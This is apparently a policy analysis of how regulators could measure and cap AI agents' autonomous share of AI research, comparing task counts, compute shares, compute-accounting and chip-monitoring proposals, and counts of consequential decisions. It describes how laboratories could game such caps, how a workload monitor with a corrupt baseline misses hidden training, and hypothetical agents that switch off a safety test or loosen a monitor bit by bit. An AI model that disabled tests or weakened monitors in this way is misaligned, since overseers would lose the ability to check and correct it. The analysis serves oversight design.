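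Other errors may make agents look worse than they are. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that some requests are ambiguous or impossible and that the tools agents use sometimes fail. After adjusting for this, he estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. He estimates about nine minutes at the same success rate for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. He also notes that OpenAI updated its method between its two reports, so the September and November figures should not be joined into one trend.

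Naam's estimates suggest that the jobs agents can do reliably are mostly short. A task count gives a nine-minute job and a two-day job the same weight, so it could put the autonomous share very high even if people still did most of the long work.

### The share of code that AI writes

The share of code written by AI is a crude task count in which each line, or sometimes each character, is a task. It is popular because software records it with almost no effort. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave an early figure of this type in October 2024, telling investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

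Such figures show who wrote the code but very little about autonomy. An engineer who tells an agent exactly what each function should do raises the AI share as much as one who leaves an agent to work alone all night. Three months after the 80 percent figure, Anthropic's index put the share of the company's research and development led by Claude at only 26 percent.

Low-value code also inflates the share. Redwood Research argued that even if AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that for code accepted into a company's repositories, this could be true only if the quality of that code had fallen a long way. In the reader's experience, good developers take responsibility for what they submit.

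The objection has some force, but good code can still have little value. A well-written tool that two people use once contributes little to the next model. Anthropic's figures fit this reading. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Many of its staff think that Claude's code is now about as good as human code, yet the company calls this growth "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much output, and the company suspects that even this was too high.

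With eightfold growth, AI's share of the code can also rise without AI replacing anyone. If engineers had kept writing as much code by hand as in 2024, their code would be one eighth of the total and Claude's share would be 87.5 percent. Since "more than 80 percent" could mean 81 or 95, readers cannot tell from the published figures whether people now write more or less code by hand than in 2024.

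### Splitting and bundling

A laboratory can lower its autonomous share of tasks by combining agent jobs into larger tasks. Suppose managers at the example laboratory ask staff to file five related agent jobs under one ticket. The agents do the same work, but their 7,000 tasks become 1,400. People still close 3,000 tasks, so the total falls to 4,400 and the autonomous share drops from 70 to 32 percent. Filing six jobs under each ticket would lower the share to 28 percent, below a 30 percent cap.

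Splitting the tasks that people do has the same effect. If each of the 3,000 becomes five, the agents have 7,000 out of 22,000, which is again 32 percent. A laboratory that does both has 1,400 autonomous tasks out of 16,400, or less than 9 percent. In general, if the true share is s and the laboratory makes agents' tasks k times larger relative to people's, the reported share becomes

s/(s + k(1 − s)).

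Filing related jobs together may be good practice, so an auditor would struggle to show that a company did it to get around the cap.

Researchers may also bundle tasks without intending to game the rule. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. A researcher who used to give an agent five small jobs, checking each result before assigning the next, may now give it one large job and check only the final result. The agent is working more autonomously, but its task count has fallen from five to one. A cap on the number of tasks would therefore become looser as researchers checked the agent's work less often.

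A task count can also overstate the agents' share of the work. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude reads proposed code changes before they merge. If the example laboratory used a similar reviewer for all its work and logged each review as a separate task, agents would do 10,000 more tasks a month. Their share would rise to 85 percent (17,000 of 20,000 tasks) because the laboratory had added a safety check. A workable rule would have to specify which automatic steps count as part of another task.

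### A fixed list, weights and outside samples

A fixed list removes the incentive to bundle tasks, because monitoring training runs remains one item however a laboratory divides the work into tickets. But the regulator needs a rule for when an item counts as autonomous, and the result depends heavily on that rule. Suppose the list consisted of the five types of task in the table of OpenAI's success rates. If an item counts once agents complete at least 75 percent of such tasks alone, only monitoring qualifies and the autonomous share is 20 percent. If the threshold is 30 percent, three of the five qualify and the share is 60 percent.

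A list also leaves out how often each kind of work occurs and how much it matters. Whoever writes it decides how much weight each area gets. If agents do seven of ten items, the share is 70 percent. If the compilers then split each of the three remaining items into three, as Epoch AI's rule might require for work that depends on taste, the share falls to 7 out of 16, or 44 percent. A laboratory could manipulate ticket counts in the same way, but the list is divided once and in public. The list would need regular revision as research changes, and each revision would reopen the argument about where to divide the work.

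Weighting tasks by importance addresses the complaint that a trivial repair counts as much as a central experiment. It also makes bundling pointless if a bundle of five jobs carries the weight of all five. But someone has to set the weights. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 tasks that people closed at the example laboratory were especially important. The autonomous share falls from 70 to 55 percent if each of those weighs as much as ten ordinary tasks, and to 28 percent if each weighs as much as fifty. Compliance with a 30 percent cap would then depend on a weight that can't be determined from any record, and the laboratory would have an incentive to rate its people's work as important.

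Importance may also become clear only afterwards. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes how researchers worked with Codex on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in November. One of them said that the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. At the time, that suggestion would have looked like any other reply in a long session. (Weighting each task by the time a person would have needed avoids judging importance, but it turns the task count into the human-hour basis.)

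Outside auditors could instead draw a random sample of tickets and split the work in each into jobs by a common standard. If they sample a tenth of the example laboratory's 4,400 tickets after the bundling, they should find about 140 agent tickets and 300 human ones. With five jobs in each agent ticket and one in each human ticket, the sample contains about 700 agent jobs and 300 human jobs, so the agents' share is again 70 percent.

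Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a study showing that part of this is practical. The researchers took the merged changes of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and had language models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8 percent of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Outsiders can therefore size work with little effort when the code is public and a model makes the estimates. The code that trains frontier models is secret, so sizing that work would require a laboratory to let auditors read some of its most valuable research.

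Human checking is much slower. A Princeton-based team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of two agent projects for AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Most tickets would be far quicker to read, but enforcing a cap would require reading many of them. A random sample of 400 tasks out of 10,000 can estimate a share near 70 percent to within about four and a half points (at the usual 95 percent confidence). Narrowing that to two points for one month at one small laboratory takes about 1,700 tasks, or 850 hours of expert time at half an hour per task.

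### Task counts on the three tests

Within one laboratory, a task count is fairly measurable. Two auditors with the same 10,000 tickets and the same agent logs would get the same result, say 70 percent, if they only had to check whether an agent closed each ticket without help. If they also had to check whether the agent succeeded, they might disagree, because work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar notes of OpenAI's agents. Comparing laboratories is much harder, because until they share a definition of a task, 40 percent at one company and 60 percent at another could describe the same division of work.

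A cap based on task counts is very easy to game. A company can cut its share by more than half by changing how it files tickets, and the only reliable defence is for outsiders to sample the tickets and open them.

Task counts are also a poor guide to whether AI progress is speeding up. In the Princeton team's study, frontier agents spent up to six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They took both projects from first experiments to finished papers, so a ticket system would have recorded a long series of completed tasks. The researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but the study shows that agents can complete many steps without producing useful research.

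The count is more useful for oversight if the regulator looks at the number of tasks as well as the share. The example laboratory's 7,000 autonomous tasks a month come to 70 for each of its 100 researchers. Checking each task for half an hour would take a researcher 35 of the month's 160 working hours, which is demanding but possible. If the laboratory bundles every five tasks into one ticket, each researcher has only 14 tickets to check. At half an hour per ticket, checking takes seven hours, so the same work gets a fifth of the attention.

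## Shares of experiment and inference compute

Unlike research tasks, chip time has a natural unit. If a laboratory files five agent jobs under one ticket instead of five, its task count falls, but the jobs use the same number of chip-hours. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this natural unit among the reasons for basing verification on compute. Outsiders can measure computing resources in several ways, and only a few companies have enough to build frontier models. The brief says it is possible, now or in the near future, to verify how much compute a company has and how the company divides it among uses.

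"The agents' share of compute" could mean the share used by experiments that agents start on their own, or the share used to run the agents themselves.

### Two fractions of the same month

The *unasked share* is the fraction of experiment compute used by runs that agents launched without a person first requesting or approving them. The example laboratory used 120,000 of its 800,000 experiment chip-hours on such runs, so its unasked share is 15 percent. The *inference share* is the fraction of all research compute that a laboratory uses to run its agents. The example laboratory used 200,000 of its 1,000,000 research chip-hours for this, so its inference share is 20 percent.

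| | Unasked share | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | 120,000 chip-hours of unasked runs | 200,000 chip-hours of running agents |
| Denominator | 800,000 chip-hours of experiments | 1,000,000 chip-hours of research compute |
| Share | 15% | 20% |
| Largest numerator under a 30% cap, if the rest stays the same | about 291,000 chip-hours | about 343,000 chip-hours |

The laboratory complies with a 30 percent cap on either measure, although agents closed 70 percent of its tasks alone. A regulator could also add the two numerators, reasoning that agents control both the chips they run on and the experiments they start unasked. The total would be 320,000 of 1,000,000 chip-hours, or 32 percent, which exceeds the cap. A law that only limited agents to "30 percent of research compute" could be read in any of these three ways.

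Neither fraction includes human work, because people's thinking uses no chips. The example laboratory could dismiss half its researchers and still report 15 and 20 percent if its agents and experiments carried on as before. Hiring people would entitle a laboratory to more agent work under a cap measured in tasks or hours, but not under a cap on these fractions. A laboratory can instead raise its allowance by buying chips. Under a 20 percent cap on the inference share, every four chip-hours added to experiments permit one more chip-hour of agents.

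### Requests, large runs and influence

The unasked share depends on what counts as a request. In the earlier example of a weekend search for a better training setting, the agent chose and designed all forty experiments, but none would add to the unasked share because the researcher had requested them in a broad sense. Suppose 400,000 of the example laboratory's other 680,000 chip-hours went to experiments of this kind. Counting them as autonomous would raise the share from 15 percent to 65 percent.

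A single large training run can also distort the monthly share. If 500,000 of the 800,000 chip-hours went to one run that the laboratory's leaders had planned for months, the 120,000 unasked chip-hours would be 15 percent of the total. In a month without such a run, the total would fall to 300,000 and the same 120,000 would be 40 percent. The laboratory would then break a 30 percent cap although its agents had done nothing new. A regulator could average the figures over a year or count the largest runs separately.

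Chip time also doesn't capture how much an agent influenced a run that a person launched. The setting from the weekend's experiments may go into the next large run and affect everything the new model learns, but all of that run's compute counts as human because a person started it.

### What counts as running an agent

The inference share reflects how heavily a laboratory uses agents more than how much they do alone. An agent whose supervisor corrects it every ten minutes may use as many chip-hours as one that nobody checks all weekend. The example laboratory's 200,000 chip-hours include both kinds of use, and a log of chip use alone is not enough to separate them.

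The boundary between inference and experiments is also not always clear. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that forms part of a laboratory's training programme. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of the second kind, because the model's practice attempts, known as rollouts, are technically inference but their purpose is training. If 300,000 of the example laboratory's 800,000 experiment chip-hours were for rollouts, and an auditor counted them as inference instead, the inference share would rise from 20 to 50 percent.

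Ambiguities like this are common in compute accounting, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that they create loopholes. One aim of the seven accounting principles they propose is to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. A cap on the inference share could discourage monitoring, much as a task count can penalise automated code review. If the example laboratory used another 40,000 chip-hours to run a model that watches its agents for misbehaviour, and the rule counted this as agent inference, the share would rise to 23 percent. A sensible rule would leave monitoring out of the numerator, but auditors would then have to check that compute reported as monitoring was actually used for it.

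### Keeping accounts of compute

To calculate either share, a regulator needs a record of what each chip was used for. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, wants companies to keep such records, have auditors check them and publish the totals. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI progress depends on these disclosures. Without them, a company could do prohibited work on chips that nobody is monitoring.

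*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this accounting could work. Each company would first log every workload, meaning every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would list the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time window, and would classify the job as research, inference for customers, inference inside the company, or monitoring. Research entries would also identify the job's owner, code and datasets. Inference entries would include the model, the number of tokens, usually the transcript, and whether the output later feeds into training.

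The log also connects jobs to agents. Each research entry points to the agent, if any, that started the job, and to any workloads and agents that the job started. Entries for internal inference point to the research jobs that the inference launched. An auditor who found a suspicious training job could therefore trace it to an agent, and then to the access key that agent ran under.

The company next converts its different chips to one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The choice of conversion rate can change a share considerably. Suppose the example laboratory runs its experiments on new chips that are twice as fast as the old ones it uses for agents. In old-chip hours, its experiments come to 1,600,000 and its agents to 200,000, so the inference share is 11 percent. If the agents had the new chips and the experiments the old ones, the share would be 33 percent. In raw chip-hours, it is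 20 percent in both cases. A new chip may also be three times as fast as an old one at inference but only twice as fast at training, so no single rate is right for both. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the rates they use.

The company next classifies the work as capabilities research or not, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen define capabilities research broadly, as work with any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports these activities. They admit that a precise definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle, for example in spare machines or racks not yet in use.

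Every two weeks or so, the company would then publish its allocation, along with its method, an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. A project's chance of being sampled would be proportional to its compute.

This sample is small, but it would probably reveal substantial mislabelling. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute is really capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects comes from that tenth is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. The chance is 79 percent if the share is a twentieth and 45 percent if it is a fiftieth. Four independent samples over two months would raise that last figure to 91 percent. These figures assume that a reader can recognise capabilities research from the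 company's own description, which would often be difficult.

Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen recommend putting the disclosure at first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with serious liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully themselves to avoid signing something false.

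Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around the rules. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under such pressure. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, auditors could easily tell whether a company had cut capabilities research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth. But under a 15 percent cap, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows.

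### A cap on capabilities research is not a cap on autonomy

The proposal illustrates its purpose with two invented allocations, one for a company under no limit and one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | No limit | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
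| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100 percent, apparently because they leave out customer inference whose output the company later uses for training. The proposal adds this inference to capabilities research. With that addition, the company's total for capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent.

In the version they posted on the AI Futures Project's blog a day later, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", the runaway acceleration that could follow if AI improves AI, by roughly a year. They expect a year would probably not be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and they would use it to prepare stronger measures. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

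The cap in this proposal limits how much capabilities research a company does, whether people or agents do it. If two companies each devoted 20 percent of their compute to such research, they would comply equally, even if people launched every job at one and agents launched every job at the other. If the example laboratory cut all its experiments by 70 percent, it would have 36,000 unasked chip-hours out of 240,000, so its unasked share would still be 15 percent. The cut would reduce the amount of autonomous research, which may be more important than the share, but people would be doing less research too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also lists limiting compute and limiting the use of AI to automate research as separate options.

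The same accounts could still support a cap on autonomy. They already include the agent that started each job, the hardest detail to reconstruct afterwards. Dean and Larsen's log fields do not include whether a person requested or approved the job before it started. A regulator would have to add that field, preferably with the text of the request, so that an auditor could see whether someone had asked for a particular experiment or just for "a better setting".

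Chains of agents would also need a rule. If a person starts an agent that starts a second agent, and the second agent launches a training job, the log contains the whole chain, but someone has to decide whether the person's original request still covers that job. To measure the inference share, the company would have to split its internal inference further, because Dean and Larsen's category combines coding agents with evaluations and rollouts.

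A cap on capabilities research deliberately exempts safety research, but agents could do that without supervision too. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to slow progress in capabilities. There is little reason for it if the aim is to preserve human oversight, because the exempt work could include agents designing the tests that their successors must pass. A regulator who borrowed the accounts for a cap on autonomous research without reconsidering the exemption would apply the cap to the wrong set of jobs.

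### Minimum shares for customers and published safety work

An earlier AI Futures Project proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), instead sets minimums for other uses of compute. It suggests that a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including secret work on more capable models. The proposal also describes a 100 percent minimum for customers as one way to enforce a temporary pause.

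Under the publication rule, auditors would only have to check that the company had published all the code and results from the 25 percent, with limited exceptions. They would not have to separate safety research from capabilities research. A company would have little reason to put its best capabilities research there, since its competitors could read it. Outsiders would also notice flagrant violations. The government would adjust the minimums according to how capable frontier models were becoming, measured, for example, by an index that combines many benchmarks.

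These minimums do not limit autonomy either. Agents could carry out all of the published safety research, and all of the work in the remaining 5 percent, without any human involvement. Lifland and colleagues come closer to the problem in another option, under which independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates and the government would set a maximum. To enforce it, they write, auditors must be able to identify the interactions in which AI systems are automating AI research. A cap on autonomous research needs the same information. (They also consider limiting which models may do research at all.)

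Percentages are also a weak limit when companies are buying chips quickly, because if a company triples its compute, the 5 percent outside the minimums triples too. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* therefore recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for internal research, as the first of several layers. This is the absolute cap discussed earlier, with K measured in chip-hours.

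Another choice is whether a limit should cover small experiments or only big training runs. Lifland argues for covering both, because if a rule delays large runs but leaves other research alone, better methods accumulate unused and progress may come suddenly once a large run is approved. By this argument, the 120,000 unasked chip-hours belong under a cap even if each run is tiny compared with training a frontier model.

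### Compute distribution and capital share

Chan and colleagues recommend tracking compute for a more modest purpose, to find out how far automation has gone. Their metrics include the distribution of a company's compute among its uses and the company's *capital share*, the fraction of research spending that goes to capital such as computing instead of staff. They suggest that governments set up systems for reporting both confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and that outside researchers start estimating the distribution of compute from public sources.

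Capital share changes with staffing, while the two compute shares do not. Suppose the example laboratory pays $4 per chip-hour and $40,000 a month per researcher, and spends $4 million a month on compute and the same on researchers. Its capital share is 50 percent. If it dismisses 25 researchers and keeps the same compute, the share rises to 57 percent, which may indicate that agents have replaced them. But if nobody leaves and the price of a chip-hour rises to $6, the share rises to 60 percent. An auditor would also need the staffing figures to tell the two cases apart.

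Chan and colleagues do not expect any one of their metrics to correspond perfectly to automation, and they intend several to be used together so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Combining metrics is reasonable for monitoring a trend, but a cap needs a particular quantity and a numerical limit.

### Efficiency drift

A fixed cap on the inference share allows more work by agents as they become more efficient. If, a year from now, the example laboratory's agents do the same work with 100,000 chip-hours instead of 200,000, total research compute falls to 900,000 chip-hours and the inference share drops from 20 to 11 percent.

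A laboratory at its limit would probably use the savings to do more. The table assumes a 20 percent cap and 800,000 chip-hours of experiments throughout.

| Chip time agents need for the same work | Inference for the original month's work | Inference share | Agent work the cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 200,000 chip-hours | 20% | the original amount |
| Half | 100,000 chip-hours | 11% | 2 times |
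| A quarter | 50,000 chip-hours | 6% | 4 times |
| An eighth | 25,000 chip-hours | 3% | 8 times |

After the compute needed per task had halved three times, the laboratory's agents could do eight times as much work under the same limit. Their share of compute may also rise without their completing more tasks, if newer models work better when they spend more tokens on each problem.

The unasked share, by contrast, stays at 15 percent if every experiment needs half the compute, because the laboratory then uses 60,000 unasked chip-hours out of 400,000. But each chip-hour supports twice as much research. A laboratory that keeps using 800,000 chip-hours can run twice as many unasked experiments as before at the same share. An absolute limit of 120,000 chip-hours would allow the same doubling.

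Limits on training compute have long faced the problem that the same amount of compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown explain that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls as chips become cheaper and algorithms improve. More companies can then afford that level, and those with the most compute can go beyond it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They expect a model trained at that limit when the treaty takes effect to be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same compute today, so the parties could change the limit later.

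Fisheries have long had a similar problem, which managers call "effort creep". Authorities try to limit the catch by limiting fishing effort, such as the number of boats or their days at sea. Owners then fit stronger engines, better nets and electronic fish finders, so they catch more fish per permitted day. If boats became 3 percent more effective each year, a fleet with a fixed number of days could catch about a third more from the same stock after ten years, and twice as much after about 23. Software can improve much faster than boats, so a compute cap might need correcting every few months.

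Many fisheries limit the catch directly instead. The equivalent for AI would be to limit the research that agents complete, but that is much harder to measure than a catch of fish. A regulator that kept a compute cap could correct for efficiency by having auditors test agents on the same set of research tasks every quarter. If agents needed half as much chip time as before, each chip-hour of inference would count double. The example laboratory's 100,000 chip-hours would count as 200,000, and its inference share would return to 20 percent. But the correction would depend on the chosen tasks, and a laboratory might improve its agents more on other work than on the test. The regulator would also have to decide how to treat work that agents could not do when the cap began.

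### Checking the figures and getting around them

According to Lifland, auditors have to verify that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims and that the company is using no other compute. A company could evade the first check mainly by misclassifying work, and the second by having work done on outside compute that its accounts do not cover.

Dean and Larsen worry most about these two possibilities, partly because either can happen without anyone explicitly lying. A team may sincerely consider its project safety research, or buy a service from another firm without thinking of it as part of the company's own research. Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is doing neither, which would at least make someone responsible for checking.

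Outside compute is especially a problem for the inference share. Lifland notes that a company might use another company's publicly available models for its own AI research. The agents' chip-hours would then appear in the other company's accounts as serving a customer. For the unasked share, misclassification is a bigger problem than outside compute. A job counts as human rather than autonomous if the records include a request from a person, even if that request took a few seconds and covered hundreds of runs.

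A laboratory has less incentive to inflate the total than it does with task counts. The example laboratory would need another 400,000 chip-hours a month to lower its unasked share from 15 to 10 percent by running extra experiments at people's request. At $4 each, those would cost $1.6 million a month, whereas dividing tickets into smaller ones costs almost nothing. But a laboratory with useful experiments waiting for chips might not mind the expense.

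Physical measurements could provide a check that does not depend on the company's own logs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a chip drew while idle, training a model or running one. A monitor fitted only to permitted work (here, idling and inference) flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows with prohibited training, even when the training was disguised. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for every chip at the example laboratory, a million chip-hours a month would produce more than 100,000 false alarms, so the method would need a way to filter them.

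Kimpson also found that if the monitor's recording of permitted work is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Even a perfect monitor of this type would show only what kind of work a chip was doing. It could help an auditor check the split between experiments and inference, but the current looks the same whether a person or an agent started the job.

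More thorough systems are in development. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one that taps the network connections of a company's servers and repeats some of the computations to check what ran. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert who writes as David (in Somerville), concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. That overview is mainly about treaties between countries that expect each other to cheat. An auditor inside one company, with legal access to its logs and staff, has an easier job and could start sooner.

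Such an auditor could measure the inference share more reliably than the unasked share. Two auditors with the same logs should arrive at nearly the same inference share once the rule settles how to convert between chips and how to classify rollouts and monitoring. They might easily disagree about the unasked share, because they would have to read requests and judge what each one covered. Recording the request when the job starts would narrow the disagreement but not remove it.

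### What chip time can and cannot show about risk

The inference share is a poor guide to oversight, since close supervision does not lower it and monitoring can raise it. It is somewhat useful as a sign of speed, because a laboratory that gives agents much more compute presumably expects them to do more research. Changes in efficiency weaken this connection over time, and how much the extra work speeds up progress depends on whether compute or labour is the bottleneck.

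The unasked share tracks the oversight problem more closely. It rises when agents use a larger part of the laboratory's chips for experiments that no person requested, and larger experiments add more to it. One unasked run of 100,000 chip-hours should worry a supervisor more than a hundred unasked runs of ten chip-hours each, but a task count would rank the hundred runs as the greater concern. An auditor with limited time could use the log to check the largest unasked runs first.

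Weighting by compute fails when an action uses little compute but has large consequences. An agent that changes a few lines of training code, or deletes a safety test that every new model must pass, may use less than one chip-hour. If the change goes into a run that people launched, the unasked share does not change.

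## Shares of consequential decisions

The decision basis limits the fraction of consequential decisions that agents may make. It is better suited than a share of compute or a task count to choices such as deleting a safety test. The deletion uses very little compute, and a task count treats it the same as correcting a spelling mistake.

The example laboratory took 40 consequential decisions in its month. Agents made 2 of them alone, which is 5 percent. People approved another 14 on an agent's advice, each within a minute. If those approvals count as the agents' decisions, the share rises to 40 percent, so whether the laboratory meets a 30 percent cap depends on how they are counted.

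### What makes a decision consequential

One way to tell whether a choice materially changes training, testing or deployment is to imagine that it had been made differently. The choice was consequential if the next model would be noticeably different, testing would produce different findings, or the model would reach different people or systems.

Launching a large training run is the clearest case of a consequential decision, since it has a date, a budget and usually a signed approval. A rule would still need a minimum size, for instance 50,000 chip-hours. A laboratory could stay below that by stopping at 45,000 chip-hours and starting a "new" run from the saved model, so auditors would have to count a run and its continuations together.

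Choosing a research direction can matter more than any single run, and Chan and colleagues include it among the high-stakes decisions they want companies to track. But there is often no clear moment when the choice is made. A laboratory may drift towards a new training method because two researchers became interested, an agent's summary of the literature made the method look promising, and the first results were good. A workable rule would count the decision as made when the laboratory commits a certain amount of staff time or chips. Agents may have some ability to make such choices well. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

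Merging a change into the training recipe is harder to classify. The recipe is the settings, data and procedures for the next large run, and a busy laboratory may merge hundreds of changes into it. Most barely affect the model, and the laboratory may not know which ones mattered until after the run. It could count a change as consequential if it improved small test runs by more than a set amount, but that would miss a change that doesn't affect test scores and makes the model more likely to hide its mistakes.

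Altering an evaluation or a monitor (a program that watches agents for misbehaviour) changes what the laboratory knows about a model, but not the model itself. Suppose an agent tidying up the test suite switches off a safety test that sometimes times out. The next model will never face that test, even though the change looks like routine maintenance. It is safest to count every change that removes a test or loosens a monitor as consequential, however small.

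The last case is using a new model inside the laboratory. A rule that equated deployment with release to customers would not cover it. Bodkin and colleagues note that laboratories used Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not publicly deployed. Internal use also tends to spread in stages. One researcher tries the model, then a whole team does, and some weeks later agents running on it can edit the training code. Each step that gives the model access to new systems should count as a separate decision.

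These extra rules make the count easier to check, but they may also move it further from the original worry. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who raised this objection to red lines for automated research in general, saying that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion.

### Why a plain count misleads

Even with an agreed list of decisions, 5 percent of them can account for very little or very much of the total effect. Suppose three of the 40 decisions account for half of the month's effect on the next model, the other 37 account for the rest, and effects are equal within each group. The agents' two decisions would account for less than 3 percent of the effect if they were among the 37, but 33 percent if they were among the three. Weighting the decisions would correct this in principle, but the weights would be as hard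 to verify as they are for tasks.

Other choices are too small to count individually but large in combination. Suppose agents find 200 improvements to the data and training code, each of which makes training half a percent more efficient. If the gains multiply, training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient (1.005²⁰⁰). In practice some gains would overlap, so the total would be smaller. Still, if only changes worth at least 5 percent counted as consequential, the agents' share would be zero, even though they might have produced the largest gain of the year.

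Safety can erode in the same way. Suppose an agent responsible for reducing false alarms adjusts a monitor once a week, and each adjustment makes the monitor flag 2 percent fewer actions than before. After a year, the monitor flags about 35 percent as many actions as it did at the start. This is the reason to count every loosening of a monitor, even a trivial one.

For the recipe, a laboratory could group related changes and count each group. Bodkin and colleagues' proposal for audits uses such a unit, called a *contribution*. A contribution is a meaningful piece of research work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which some person or team is accountable. Its purpose and effect define it, so hundreds of code changes or agent runs can form a single contribution. The count would then include the 200 improvements, but as one decision or ten, depending on who groups them.

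### When an approval makes a decision human

The example laboratory's share also depends on how much a person has to contribute. Suppose people spent longer on the other 24 decisions but adopted an agent's recommendation unchanged in 10 of them.

| A decision counts as the agents' if | Decisions | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| agents made it alone | 2 | 5% |
| agents made it alone, or a person approved their advice within a minute | 16 | 40% |
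| agents made it alone, or a person adopted their advice unchanged after any length of time | 26 | 65% |

The one-minute rule is easy to apply, but the laboratory could easily satisfy it without reviewing decisions more carefully. A 30 percent cap allows 12 of the 40 decisions, so managers would only have to wait a little longer before four of their 14 approvals. The rule can also misclassify decisions even when nobody is trying to evade it. A manager may approve a proposal quickly after a two-hour meeting about it, or leave one open for an hour and then approve it unread.

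Chan and colleagues propose a short survey of the people involved in each high-stakes decision at a laboratory. Respondents would report whether AI had proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people largely adopted, or raised a risk that changed the outcome. They would also rate how crucial the AI's part was and describe any oversight of it. A laboratory could add these questions to the sign-off it already requires for large runs. Chan and colleagues recognise that researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations, and a cap would give them another reason to do so.

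The question about options is especially useful. If the agent in the weekend search had shown the researcher only the best two of its forty settings, the researcher would have made the final choice, but the agent would already have eliminated 38 of the 39 rejected settings.

People can also decide once for many cases. A research lead might allow agents to merge any change that passes all tests and improves a benchmark by 1 percent. If agents then merge a hundred changes, the laboratory could record one human decision or a hundred autonomous ones. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, already advocates this way of working. Bodkin and colleagues summarise his published steps of AI adoption. On the third step, people get involved only in exceptional cases, and on the fourth, Claude itself starts most of the agents. Cherny places Anthropic on the third step and says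 it is moving towards the fourth.

### The 2024 red line

A 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of scientists from several countries, would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes this red line as also covering the improvement of other AI systems. The broader version fits laboratories better, because an agent that edits a training recipe usually improves its successor rather than itself.

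Treated as a cap, the red line allows no unapproved improvements. The two decisions that agents made alone at the example laboratory would break it if they improved a model. The 14 quick approvals would count as "approval", but "assistance" seems to require more than clicking a button, and the statement does not specify how much more.

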